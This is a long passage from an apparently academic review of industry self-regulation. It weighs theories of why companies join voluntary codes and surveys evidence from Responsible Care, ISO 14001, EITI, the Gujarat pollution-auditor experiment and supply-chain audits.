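In some industries, exposure hurts competitors as well as the company at fault. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and Barnett and King report that insurers became warier of chemical companies in general. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the founding chairman of the American nuclear operators' institute called each operator "a hostage of each other licensee".

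King, Lenox and Barnett named this a reputation commons in 2002, by analogy with a fishery that one reckless boat can ruin for the rest. One company's accident hurts its rivals when outsiders can't tell which companies are dangerous, or find it easier to apply one policy to all. If an accident costs the company responsible 15 and each of its 20 rivals 1, the rivals together lose 20, more than the company itself, so they have good reason to pay for inspections at plants they don't own.

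But they have limited power over a company that ignores the findings. Lenox points out that American competition law restricts collective fines and boycotts, and that a member can escape any punishment by resigning. Rivals may also find it cheaper to protect the industry's name without changing anyone's conduct. Barnett and King describe how companies can lobby together, advertise, or explain the risks to a plant's neighbours beforehand so that they learn nothing new from an accident. Companies that suffer from each other's scandals have reason both to prevent and to conceal them, and a confidential peer review could serve either purpose.

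A better industry reputation also benefits companies outside the code, so it isn't obvious why any company pays for membership. *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* gives two possible reasons. Members may get something that outsiders don't, as club theory assumes, or they may pay to sustain an institution that helps the whole industry.

The threat of a new law creates a similar shared interest. Abbott and Snidal place codes on a "Governance Triangle" by the roles different actors play in running them. A code that companies run alone is the most likely to exist mainly to prevent legislation. Potoski and Prakash call this motive pre-emption, and economists including Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) have modelled it.

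Suppose a law would cost each company 20, and a code reduces the chance of that law from 50% to 20%. The code is then worth 6 to every company in the industry, whether or not it joins. If membership costs 4, a small company does best to stay out and let others pay. A large company may reason that if it left, the code would lose credibility with legislators and the chance of a law would rise by 25 percentage points. Leaving would cost it 5 and save it 4, so it stays. On this view, the largest and most visible companies join but do only as much as is needed to prevent the law, so they should do less if the threat of a law fades.

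Pre-emption can't be the whole explanation. Potoski and Prakash object that it doesn't explain why NGOs, which gain nothing from helping companies avoid a law, set up codes in forestry and fishing. The founders' motives also may not determine how a code later develops. The American paper industry created a forestry programme in response to a code backed by environmental groups. It made the programme's standards stricter after those groups attacked them, but the groups remained unsatisfied.

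Governments can also encourage membership by treating members more leniently. The US Environmental Protection Agency promised no special treatment to participants in 33/50, its voluntary programme on toxic pollution. Yet inspection rates fell by 6.6% for participants and rose by 8% for other companies, according to a study by Innes and Sam that Potoski and Prakash cite. Fewer inspections reward careful companies, but they also lower p for careless ones.

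### Rules on paper and candour in private

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, suggest that checking may be weak because nearly everyone involved prefers it that way, whereas the theories so far attribute it to cost or bad design. They argue that organisations adopt accepted departments, policies and procedures because these bring legitimacy and money, whether or not they help with the work. The rules are general but the work varies from place to place, so staff who followed every rule would often do the job badly, and close inspection would reveal the mismatch.

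Organisations respond by decoupling the rules from the work, and tend to avoid measuring results. Hospitals, in Meyer and Rowan's example, "treat, not cure, patients". Inspection becomes ceremonial, and managers, staff and outsiders all assume that everyone is acting in good faith. Decoupling need not be fraudulent. Employees often work hard behind the scenes to keep the organisation running, and the assumption of good faith may bring out their best work.

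If this is right, adding criteria may not make a code more believable. If a code requires a policy on the use of force, companies will write one, and an audit of that policy will check only the document. Even if the checkers are numerous and competent, p may stay close to zero because they never look at conduct. A buyer who needs a cheap, certified supplier has little reason to press them to.

The danger is greatest where results are hard to judge. Meyer and Rowan note that customers can inspect a car and the law can discredit it, but a high school graduate is much harder to discredit. By the same reasoning, it should be easier to satisfy a code on guards' conduct with paperwork alone than to satisfy EITI's rules on payments that way.

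A more hopeful view is that companies fall short because they don't know how to do better. Potoski and Prakash call this a sociological approach, in which the important gap in knowledge is between companies, not between companies and the public. Their example is the UN Global Compact, a broad code on corporate responsibility that Ruggie and Kell presented as a framework of "reference and dialogue". Members learn from each other and come to see certain conduct as unacceptable. A small supplier that joined because a large customer insisted may have nobody who knows how to assess a human rights risk, and expelling it would not teach it how.

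On this view, publicity and punishment can do harm by discouraging the admissions that members learn from. This is the best theoretical case for the confidentiality of the Voluntary Principles, but it assumes that members are willing to comply once they know how. The careless company in the example already knows what compliance involves and finds it too expensive, and confidential discussion won't change that.

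A code could reduce the conflict by treating admitted breaches differently from concealed ones. If a company reports that its guards beat a villager, the code could keep the report confidential and help with a remedy, but it could publish the finding if an outside checker discovers a beating that the company hid. Companies would then lose little by being honest and would still risk the full 15 by pretending to comply. This works only if someone can discover what companies hide, so it adds to the need for outside checks. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* likewise includes forums for discussion among the features of more effective programmes, alongside impartial evaluation and pressure from NGOs or the threat of law.

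### Strict or broad

A strict code makes membership more informative, but a broad one may do more good. Suppose 10 of an industry's 100 mines join a strict code and each prevents eight injuries a year, for a total of 80. A looser code that prevents two injuries a year at each of 60 mines prevents 120, although outsiders learn less about any one mine from its membership. The strict code prevents no injuries if it attracts only mines that were already safe. Potoski and Prakash suggest that a code with many poor performers may be more effective, provided that joining makes them improve.

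Broad membership has other advantages. Each new member makes the code's name better known and so more useful to the others, until everyone belongs and the name no longer distinguishes anyone. Broad membership also matters when companies share a reputation. *Weak Links and the Management of Reputational Interdependencies*, which studies European chlorine producers, argues that an industry's reputation is increasingly a "weak link" public good, meaning that the worst company largely determines it. A strict code that leaves out that company therefore gives the others little protection.

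Strict criteria can also make membership less informative. Some companies, which Lenox calls loners, behave well but don't join, perhaps because they dislike the paperwork. The more loners a demanding code leaves out, the less an outsider can infer about a company from its not being a member.

In *Government Clubs*, Coglianese and Nash regard the tension between attracting members and upholding standards as inherent in all clubs. Large rewards don't remove it. Among the government programmes they studied, those that offered the most relief from regulation tended to have the fewest members. A likely reason is that an agency asks for more in return when it offers more relief.

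Tiered membership is the usual compromise. LEED, an American label for green buildings, has four levels, from Certified to Platinum, so a developer can choose a level whose benefits justify its cost. Suppose the code in the numerical example adds a lower tier that costs 1.5 to satisfy and is worth 3. A company that would have to spend 12 on full compliance can now gain 1.5 by joining that tier, and some of its conduct improves. Careful companies still prefer the upper tier, where they gain 6.

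This works only if outsiders can tell the tiers apart. If they value both at 7, a careful company gains 3 in the upper tier and 5.5 in the lower one, so it moves down. The Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil, which doesn't require its members to be certified, has had this kind of trouble. Potoski and Prakash report some controversy after the Girl Scouts of the USA advertised their membership. ICoCA praises members and affiliates in identical terms, which could cause similar confusion. A deadline helps because a company that has to move up or leave within three years can't use the lower tier as a cheap permanent substitute.

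### Where the theories disagree

All of these theories allow for codes that do little. They differ on who joins, who gains, and what would happen if a code with confidential reviews began publishing them with participants' names.

| Theory | Who joins | Who gains | Effect of publishing named reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clubs and signalling | Careful companies if checks are strong, careless ones if they are weak | Members | Pretenders leave or reform, and the label gains value |
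| Shared reputation | Companies that lose most from others' accidents | The whole industry | Rivals police each other more, or report less |
| Decoupling | Companies under pressure to look responsible | Members, whatever their conduct | Better documents, same conduct |
| Learning | Companies that want help, including poor performers | Members that lack know-how | Blander reports and slower learning |
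| Threat of law | Large companies that a law would hit hard | The whole industry | Little change unless legislators read the reviews |

Barnett and King tested two of these theories by looking at the share prices of American chemical companies after accidents. If membership is a signal, members should lose less than other companies when an accident happens elsewhere in the industry, because investors regard them as safer. If the code protects a shared reputation, an accident at a member's plant should do less harm to other companies in the industry, including those that never joined.

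Changes in companies' effort over time can help show whether they joined a code to prevent legislation. If they did, their effort should fall when the threat of legislation passes, even if the code's checks stay the same. If they joined to send a signal to buyers, their effort should depend on those checks and on what buyers will pay.

Learning is harder to distinguish from free riding, because both theories predict that poor performers will join a code with weak checks. A high share of poor performers among new members is therefore consistent with either. Companies that join to learn should improve faster than similar companies outside the code, and those that started out worst should have the most to gain. Free riders, which join for the code's reputation, should improve no faster than similar non-members, however many policies they adopt.

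## Statistical comparisons of members and non-members

Most of the statistical evidence on whether membership changes conduct concerns the American chemical industry's Responsible Care code. The code ran for about fifteen years before it introduced compulsory outside checks, so researchers can study it with and without them. Chemical company executives run it and NGOs have no vote, which makes it an industry code rather than a multi-stakeholder one. The findings therefore provide evidence about checks and sanctions, but almost no evidence about the effect of giving civil society groups seats.

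### The rules of Responsible Care

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, created Responsible Care in 1989 and required every member company to adopt it. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that favourable opinion of the industry had fallen from 30% to 14% over the 1980s, the decade of the Bhopal disaster. Nash observes that American trade associations have acted as environmental regulators only in industries that the public distrusts or considers inherently unsafe.

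Responsible Care's six original codes contained over 100 management practices, which specified what companies should do but not what results they had to achieve. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount, and King and Lenox point out that a company could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. From 1996 companies could volunteer for a peer review, which covered management systems but not emissions or legal violations. A board member described the Chemical Manufacturers Association's approach to enforcement as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Its policy was to remove companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never removed one.

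In 2002 the association announced that independent auditors would have to certify each member's management system. Certification began in 2005, and every member had to complete it by the end of 2007 and renew it every three years. The auditors visit each member's headquarters and some of its plants.

The pollution studies rely on the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register to which larger American plants have had to report their emissions since 1987. Members and non-members report to the same agency under the same law, so researchers don't depend on what companies tell the association. But the plants supply their own figures, and King and Lenox note that members may report more carefully and so look dirtier, compared with non-members, than they are.

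### How joining distorts the comparison

Companies choose whether to join a code, and their reasons for joining may also affect their pollution. This can distort comparisons between members and non-members, a problem called selection bias. Suppose members cut their emissions by 10% and non-members by 4%. If the members had already ordered cleaner equipment and joined to advertise it, the code may have contributed nothing to the difference. Selection bias can also hide a real effect. Companies with old plants might join to get help and cut emissions by 2%, which is less than the non-members' 4% but more than the zero they would have cut without the code.

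Researchers have several ways to reduce this bias, and each rests on an assumption that could be wrong.

| Method | What researchers compare | How it can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | Members with non-members, after adjusting for size, sector and past emissions | The groups may differ in something nobody measured, such as the managers' attitudes |
| Matching | Members with non-members that seemed about as likely to join | The same unmeasured differences may remain |
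| Fixed effects | Each company with itself, before and after it joins or leaves | Few companies switch, and those that do may have changed for other reasons |
| Instruments | Companies that some outside circumstance pushed towards joining with companies that it did not | The circumstance may affect pollution directly |
| Difference in differences | The change among members after a new rule with the change among non-members over the same period | The two groups might have diverged anyway |

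Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about 33/50, the federal programme on toxic pollution. In a 2013 draft of their work on Responsible Care, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado point out that emissions were already falling during 33/50, and that a study that ignores this decline will credit the programme with it.

### The years without outside checks

King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. By 1996, 160 companies were members, and they owned roughly a third of the plants. The researchers weighted each chemical a plant emitted by its toxicity, because a pound of arsenic is much more harmful than a pound of alcohol. They then estimated what a plant of a given size and line of business would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that level.

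Members were larger and better known than other companies, and they polluted more than others of their size and sector. Theory predicts this adverse selection when a code has weak checks. But King and Lenox found no sign that it was getting worse. There was no surge of heavy polluters joining after 1990, and cleaner companies weren't leaving, so the collapse that adverse selection can cause did not begin in the first six years.

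Members also improved more slowly than comparable non-members, falling behind by 0.045 points each year on a scale where the standard deviation among companies was 0.8. With fixed effects, the estimate was still negative but no longer statistically significant. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about claiming that membership did harm, but more confident that it did not help.

The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. King and Lenox estimate that the average non-member's yearly improvement was about 11 percentage points greater after 1990 than before, while the average member's was less than 2 points greater. They suggest that the programme may have helped non-members more than members, perhaps by drawing critics' attention to companies outside it. If so, comparing the two groups understates the programme's total benefit, because it leaves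 out the improvement the programme caused among non-members.

In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger identify two weaknesses in King and Lenox's study. Few companies joined or left, so the fixed-effects estimate rests on a small number of cases. King and Lenox also estimated plant sizes in earlier years partly from a production ratio that plants reported unreliably. A plant whose output fell by 20% should have entered 0.8, but might have entered 8 or 80.

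Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used instrumental variables instead. A company such as Dow Chemical decides on membership for all its plants at once. If political pressure in New Jersey makes Dow more likely to join, its plant in Louisiana also becomes more likely to be a member's plant, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. The researchers could then test whether such plants became cleaner. The method fails if Dow learns in New Jersey how to reduce pollution and applies this in Louisiana, a possibility the researchers could test only indirectly.

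Their early draft found that membership did not reduce pollution on average. Only some versions of its model showed increases, of 7–9%, on a somewhat different measure from the one used in the final version. That version, published in 2013, covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001 and found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. Pollution across the sample fell by about 4% a year, so the increase offset roughly four years of the average decline. The finding that membership did not reduce pollution is therefore more certain than the estimate of how much it raised pollution.

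King and Lenox use a form of moral hazard to explain why a promise to pollute less could lead a company to pollute more. After an accident or a lawsuit, a member can point to the code as proof that it followed accepted practice, so it has less reason to spend money on the environment.

The evidence on accidents is more favourable. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covers 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001, before outside certification began. Using an instrumental variable, the researchers estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69.3%. With matching, the estimate was 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, which would save $180 million a year. The larger estimate is valid only if regulatory pressure over pollution leads companies to join but doesn't affect accidents in any other way. The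 second condition is doubtful if the equipment a company installs to reduce emissions also makes its plants safer.

One way to reconcile the two results is that accidents cost companies more than routine emissions do. An explosion can destroy a company's plant and damage its rivals' reputations, while legal emissions seldom make the news. Companies therefore have good reason to learn about safety from each other even if nobody checks their reports.

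### When certification became compulsory

By 2002, the association could argue that King and Lenox's findings were out of date. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Responsible Care's vice president said the programme had replaced its old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. King wrote for the Tuck School of Business that, according to a federal report, the research had directly helped Responsible Care "achieve its promise".

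Later studies of pollution and accidents do not bear this out. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 to estimate a difference in differences:

Effect = (members after − members before) − (non-members after − non-members before)

One study found no statistically discernible effect of certification on emissions. The result held across various models, and the study used instrumental variables to account for companies' choice to join. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) applied the same method to 1,136 plants owned by 566 companies over the same years and found no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents.

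Because members' plants started with higher emissions, comparing reductions by weight can give a different result from comparing them by percentage. If a member's plant goes from 200 tonnes to 160 and a non-member's goes from 100 to 80, both have cut emissions by 20%, but the gap between them has shrunk by 20 tonnes. In the 2013 draft, a simple comparison in pounds suggested that certification had reduced the gap by 58,000 pounds per plant. The same comparison in percentages showed no significant difference, so an advertisement for the programme could quote the first result accurately and omit the second.

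Several things may explain why the audits had so little effect. The auditors certified management systems, and a company can have an excellent system for setting and meeting targets while setting low ones. Non-members also had to do most of the same things by law, because government rules covered 75% of the activities in the original programme by 2002, compared with 13% in 1988. If Finger and Gamper-Rabindran are right that membership had already prevented many accidents, the audits had fewer left to prevent.

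The studies could also have missed a modest effect. Companies knew about the new rule in 2002, and any improvements they made before 2005 would fall in the "before" period. Some models in the 2013 draft showed larger reductions among members in 2009 and 2010, which might mean certification takes years to work. But this result was preliminary, and the published study found no effect on average.

### ISO 14001 and companies that ask for an audit

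Certification to the environmental standard ISO 14001 also requires an outside audit, but the evidence on it is more encouraging. The two most systematic comparisons, according to Vidovic and colleagues, are Potoski and Prakash's *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005) and a 2006 study by Michael Toffel. Both found that certified plants reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones, even though the audit results did not have to be public. This suggests that a confidential audit can still be useful if an outsider carries it out.

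Other studies of ISO 14001 are less consistent. A 2009 study by Michael Russo found that early adopters had lower emissions, and that emissions fell the longer a plant remained certified. King, Lenox and Terlaak found that certification had a weak negative effect on improvement in emissions. They concluded that a certificate is mainly evidence to outsiders that a company is working on its management system.

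ISO 14001 has sometimes looked better than Responsible Care, more likely because companies volunteer for it than because its audits are better. The chemical association modelled its certification on ISO 14001, and members can choose a single audit that covers both. But the association imposed certification on every member, including those that would never have asked for it. Either audits work better on willing companies, or willing companies were improving anyway and the ISO studies did not fully remove the selection bias.

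The Responsible Care studies are more convincing on this point because no single company chose when the rule would start. Some selection remains, since a company that disliked the audits could leave the association. The 2013 draft excluded plants that moved between the two groups, which kept the groups separate but left out companies that quit to avoid the auditor.

Darnall and Sides (2008), in *Assessing the Performance of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, combined the results of earlier studies of different programmes and found that participants on average did not improve more than non-participants. A pooled estimate is more precise than the individual estimates, but it retains any selection bias they contain.

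### Codes that expel members

Because Responsible Care had never expelled anyone for breaking its code, its early record can't show whether a credible threat of expulsion would have worked. Lenox and Nash (2003), in *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection*, compared four American trade association programmes and found that those prepared to expel members were less likely to attract heavier polluters. This fits the theory, but the sample is very small, and the programmes also differ in industry and in how they check members, so it is hard to attribute the result to expulsion alone.

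Companies that join the UN Global Compact commit to principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption, and report publicly on their progress every year. The Compact does not verify these reports, but it removes companies that repeatedly fail to file them. It has expelled thousands of companies, most of them for not reporting.

Berliner and Prakash (2015), in *"Bluewashing" the Firm?*, compared members with non-members among about 3,000 American companies from 2000 to 2010. Members did worse on the costly and fundamental aspects of performance, and better only on more superficial ones. This pattern is consistent with decoupling. A company with a poor record can avoid expulsion by writing a report, which costs little and barely raises its chance of exposure. Selection could explain part of the result, since companies under attack for their conduct have more reason to associate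 themselves with the UN, but even then the reporting rule did not keep them out.

### Why studies of EITI disagree

EITI assesses countries, so the comparisons use national statistics. There are far fewer countries to compare than chemical plants, and the results conflict. Sovacool and colleagues (2016), in *Energy Governance, Transnational Rules, and the Resource Curse*, studied the first 16 countries to comply with EITI's rules. On most measures, these countries did no better after compliance than before, and no better than other countries. Corrigan (2014), in *Breaking the Resource Curse*, found that dependence on natural resources did less damage to incomes and the rule of law in EITI countries, but that EITI had little effect on corruption. Papyrakis, Rieger and Gilberthorpe (2017), in *Corruption and the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative*, found that membership gave mineral-rich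 countries some protection against rising corruption.

The studies disagree partly because they use different baselines. If corruption grows in most mineral-rich countries but stays the same in one that joined EITI, comparing that country with its peers will show a benefit, but comparing it with its own past will not. The starting date also matters, because a government may begin publishing figures years before EITI judges it compliant. A study that measures the effect only from the date of compliance will count the early gains as part of the "before" period.

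Corruption is also hard to measure because the common indices rely on the opinions of experts and businesspeople. If EITI reporting reveals that $6 million in royalties is missing, a country may look more corrupt because its citizens have learned of the theft. Selection is another problem, since governments choose when to join. A reforming president may join while also replacing the head of the tax office, which would exaggerate EITI's effect, while a government in trouble may join because lenders insist, which would conceal it.

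*Has the EITI been a success?* (Rustad, Le Billon and Lujala, 2017) reviewed the evidence and found that EITI had succeeded more in building an institution and spreading its standard than in improving development. This is plausible, since EITI controls what countries publish but not how they spend their resource revenue. The national comparisons also treat EITI as a package, so they can't separate the effect of disclosure from that of Validation or the threat of suspension.

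### Reporting, outside checks and expulsion

Codes that require only reporting have a poor record where good conduct is expensive. Early Responsible Care members did not reduce pollution faster than non-members, and Global Compact members improved mainly in superficial ways. The accident study is the main exception, and it suggests that self-reporting may help where companies have their own motives to improve. But if a code relies on self-reports, membership is weak evidence that a company does anything costly to benefit others.

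The evidence on outside verification is mixed, and the test that best accounts for selection found no effect. That test covered audits of management systems, which ICoCA's certification bodies also carry out, so the result should lower confidence in what their certificates add. It applies less clearly to verifiers who measure injuries or emissions directly. None of these studies tested a code that required such measurements for membership.

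The case for expulsion rests more on theory than on statistics. The Global Compact's experience suggests that even frequent expulsions do little if a company can avoid them by filing paperwork. King and Lenox propose that sanctions work when "informed outsiders" administer them, and they contrast Responsible Care with the American nuclear operators' institute. The institute twice gave its own assessment of a plant to the federal regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The nuclear industry has few companies and relatively little competition, so the arrangement may not work as well elsewhere.

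King and Lenox also warn that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries, because performance isn't publicly recorded. Mining has no equivalent of the Toxics Release Inventory for shootings and beatings near company sites. Researchers can't make a comparable test of the Voluntary Principles until someone collects such data for both members and non-members.

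## Experiments on auditors and on public trust

Outside audits had no detectable effect on pollution or accidents in the chemical industry. One possible reason is that auditors tell their clients what they want to hear. The statistical comparisons could not test this, but a trial in the Indian state of Gujarat did, by changing who chose and paid the auditors.

### The pollution audits in Gujarat

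From 1996, the High Court of Gujarat required plants with high pollution potential to submit an audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and air emissions, and sent the results to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

Under the scheme's rules, audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certificates every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed inaccurate reports. Even so, the regulator considered the audits too unreliable to use and reviewed them mostly as a formality. Low prices may explain why the audits were unreliable. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average (a little under $500), but a proper audit of a textile plant,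 the most common kind in the area, cost an estimated 40,000. Many auditors were probably charging too little to take all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the system for about half of 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. Random assignment put 233 plants under new rules for the 2009 and 2010 audits, while the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The new rules made four changes:

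- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the auditor reported.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges came back unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched these re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

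An auditor who works at many plants is likely to be re-checked at least once, even if the chance at each visit is only 20%. If an auditor invents figures on ten visits and the re-checks are independent, the chance that none of those visits is re-checked is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also re-measured a sample of the plants that were under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with the plants' actual pollution under both sets of rules.

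### What the auditors had been reporting

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, but the re-checks found 59% of plants over the limit. Of the auditors' readings, 73% fell between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with only 19% in the re-checks. If this cluster had come from plants cutting emissions only as far as the law required, it would have appeared in the re-checks too. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

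The new rules cut that figure by about 80%, to roughly 5%, but did not end misreporting. At plants with assigned auditors, 39% of the particulate readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the re-checks.

In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported higher pollution at plants they had been assigned than at plants that had hired them. Better auditors volunteering for the new scheme therefore doesn't explain why its reports were more accurate. The higher fee doesn't explain it by making auditors richer either, since a firm could have spent the extra money on careful work at both kinds of plant.

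About six months after the last audits, the researchers sent teams to measure pollution at all the plants. Average pollution at plants under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the comparison group (a unit based on how widely readings vary from plant to plant). Nearly all the reduction was in wastewater, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the estimated reduction comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. If their readings are capped, the estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues argue against capping because these plants had records of violations and their other samples were also very dirty.

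The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, and many apparently remained over the limit afterwards. This is consistent with how the regulator used its powers, since an honest audit put mainly the worst polluters at risk of severe penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in under 10% of cases when a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in over 70% when it was more than ten times the limit.

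### Why the four changes are hard to separate

The trial shows that the package of changes worked, but not which changes were responsible. Duflo and colleagues had only 473 plants, too few to test each change on a separate group.

They also doubt that some of the changes would work alone. An auditor who gets a higher fee but faces no re-checks can just keep the extra money. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency brings in business even with occasional re-checks. And a randomly assigned auditor who is paid less than the measurements cost still has a reason to invent them.

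Non-randomised comparisons give some evidence on two of the parts. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants just as the accuracy bonuses began. Real pollution is unlikely to have jumped at that moment, so auditors had probably become more candid. The re-checks may also have improved accuracy on their own. Once the colleges began visiting plants under the old rules, audit firms that had recently had a client re-checked reported more accurately at those plants.

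The Gujarat experiment therefore doesn't prove that moving auditors' fees into a common fund will, alone, make a code's auditors honest. The full package cost about $1,300 per plant, including the plants' own spending on pollution control. Duflo and colleagues tentatively value the benefits at $7,300, though they warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions. They followed the plants for only two years, and over a longer period the people doing the re-checks might have begun to collude with the auditors.

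### Who records violations in supply chains

Clothing and electronics brands commonly send auditors to their suppliers' factories to check for violations such as child labour, unpaid wages and blocked fire exits. These audits are closer to the work of a voluntary code than Gujarat's are, because the standards come from contracts rather than a regulator. They can also fail badly. In 2012 a fire killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped behind locked exits, at a factory in Pakistan that auditors had certified to a respected labour standard weeks earlier.

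Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 audits that one large auditing company conducted at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The study is observational, since nobody assigned auditors or payment at random. The researchers compared different audits of the same factory and adjusted for how many times auditors had already visited, because factories tend to fix problems between visits. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations.

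| Feature of the audit | Difference in violations recorded |
|---|---|
| The supplier or its agent pays, instead of the buyer | 8% fewer |
| The team includes someone who has audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| All-female team, compared with all-male | About 5% more |
| Mixed team, compared with all-male | 7% more |
| The best-trained member has taken one more training course | 2% more |
| A team member has a graduate degree | No significant difference |
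| The visit is unannounced | No significant difference |

The main weakness is that the study counts only the violations auditors recorded. The researchers in Gujarat could compare audits with re-checks, but nobody re-checked these factories to see what the auditors had missed. Also, if brands chose to pay for audits when they had heard bad news about a factory, those audits would find more violations even if all auditors were equally honest. Short and colleagues consider this unlikely because managers told them that the choice of who paid did not depend on a factory's record, and that the company assigned auditors mostly by language and availability. These answers help, but they are weaker evidence than random assignment would provide.

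The 8% difference is much smaller than the 80% drop in false reports in Gujarat, but the two figures measure different things, so their ratio is not meaningful. A modest effect is about what one would expect from changing little besides who pays. The same company carried out the audits either way and had its own reputation to protect. A brand that pays for an audit may also be reluctant to hear bad news about a supplier it depends on.

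Short and colleagues recommend that auditing companies rotate their staff, since a returning auditor may look for the same problems as last time or become friendly with the managers. Rotation is cheap and seems sensible, but it is unlikely to be enough, because Gujarat already limited how long a firm could audit the same plant and false reports were still common.

### Does a trial of compulsory audits apply to a voluntary code?

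The law required plants in Gujarat to submit an audit. A plant that failed to do so risked closure, and one that polluted heavily could lose its electricity. No voluntary code has such powers, so the trial may not be relevant to codes.

Plants polluted less because accurate reports went to a regulator that punished the worst offenders, and plants that were unlikely to be punished barely changed. A code whose board receives accurate reports but does not act on them should not be expected to bring the same improvement. The closest equivalent to the regulator's penalties in a code is the loss, after a bad audit, of a certificate that a member needs to win contracts.

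There is much less reason to doubt that the finding about auditors applies to voluntary codes. Gujarat's auditors had more reason to be honest than auditors under most codes, since they could lose their licence for a false report. They misreported anyway, because the plants could hire other auditors. They were all certified, so approving auditors is not enough for a code such as ICoCA, whose members hire their own.

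The size of the problem may still differ in voluntary codes. A company that joins one voluntarily might want an honest audit to find out what is happening at its own sites. A large, well-known audit firm also has more to lose from a scandal than a small one in Surat, although Duflo and colleagues note that this risk has not reliably kept American financial auditors and rating agencies honest. The 29% figure should therefore not be applied to ICoCA or any other code.

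Two of the remedies, assigned auditors and repeat measurements, would also be harder to use in a code. A plant in Gujarat could not legally refuse its assigned auditor, but a member of a code can resign or move to a rival code that lets it choose. Assignment works only if the company values membership more than the freedom to pick a friendly auditor. The colleges could take a second reading from the same chimney ten days later, but a code's auditors cannot re-measure a past event such as a beating. A second team could interview the same guards and villagers, which would reveal a lazy auditor but might not reveal an incident that everyone had agreed to hide.

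If the people who run a code want accurate reports, there is therefore a good case for assigning the auditors, paying them from a common fund and re-checking their work, all together. They have no reason to expect better conduct from members unless members stand to lose something from an accurate report.

### Do voluntary codes weaken support for laws?

Companies may join a code to prevent legislation, but this works only if the code makes people less keen on a law. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested this in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* with experiments on voters, environmental activists and government officials. They gave participants information about voluntary environmental programmes and measured their support for government regulation. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter laws, even the activists, whom one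 would expect to be the hardest to reassure.

One of the three researchers, writing for Stanford GSB (2019), suggests that companies use such programmes to signal that they are already dealing with the problem, so that investing in onerous regulation seems unnecessary.

The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. An earlier draft, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017), reported that the effect appeared only when nearly all companies joined. It is therefore uncertain whether a programme covering half an industry reassures anyone.

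If breadth matters this much, it changes the incentive to free ride. In the earlier example, a code that made a law less likely was worth 6 to every company, while membership cost 4, so a small company was better off staying out. If the code works only when all ten companies in an industry belong, a company that leaves saves 4 and loses 6, so it stays. But if one company is sure to refuse, the other nine would pay 4 for nothing, so they have no reason to join either. Pre-emption should therefore be easiest in an industry with few companies, where each can see what the others are doing.

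The need for every company to join also affects how strict the rules are likely to be, because the most reluctant company has to accept them. The experiments suggest that even modest rules are enough to weaken support for a law. The public may therefore be most reassured by a code that includes every company, even though membership then reveals the least about any one of them.

Weaker support for a law is not always a bad result. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, a later article on the same question, points out that self-regulation can cost less to run than public regulation, so society may gain when it replaces a law. But the gain may be smaller than a law would have brought, and it depends on companies doing what they promised. People who stop demanding a law are responding sensibly if the programme solves the problem, but they have been misled if it doesn't.

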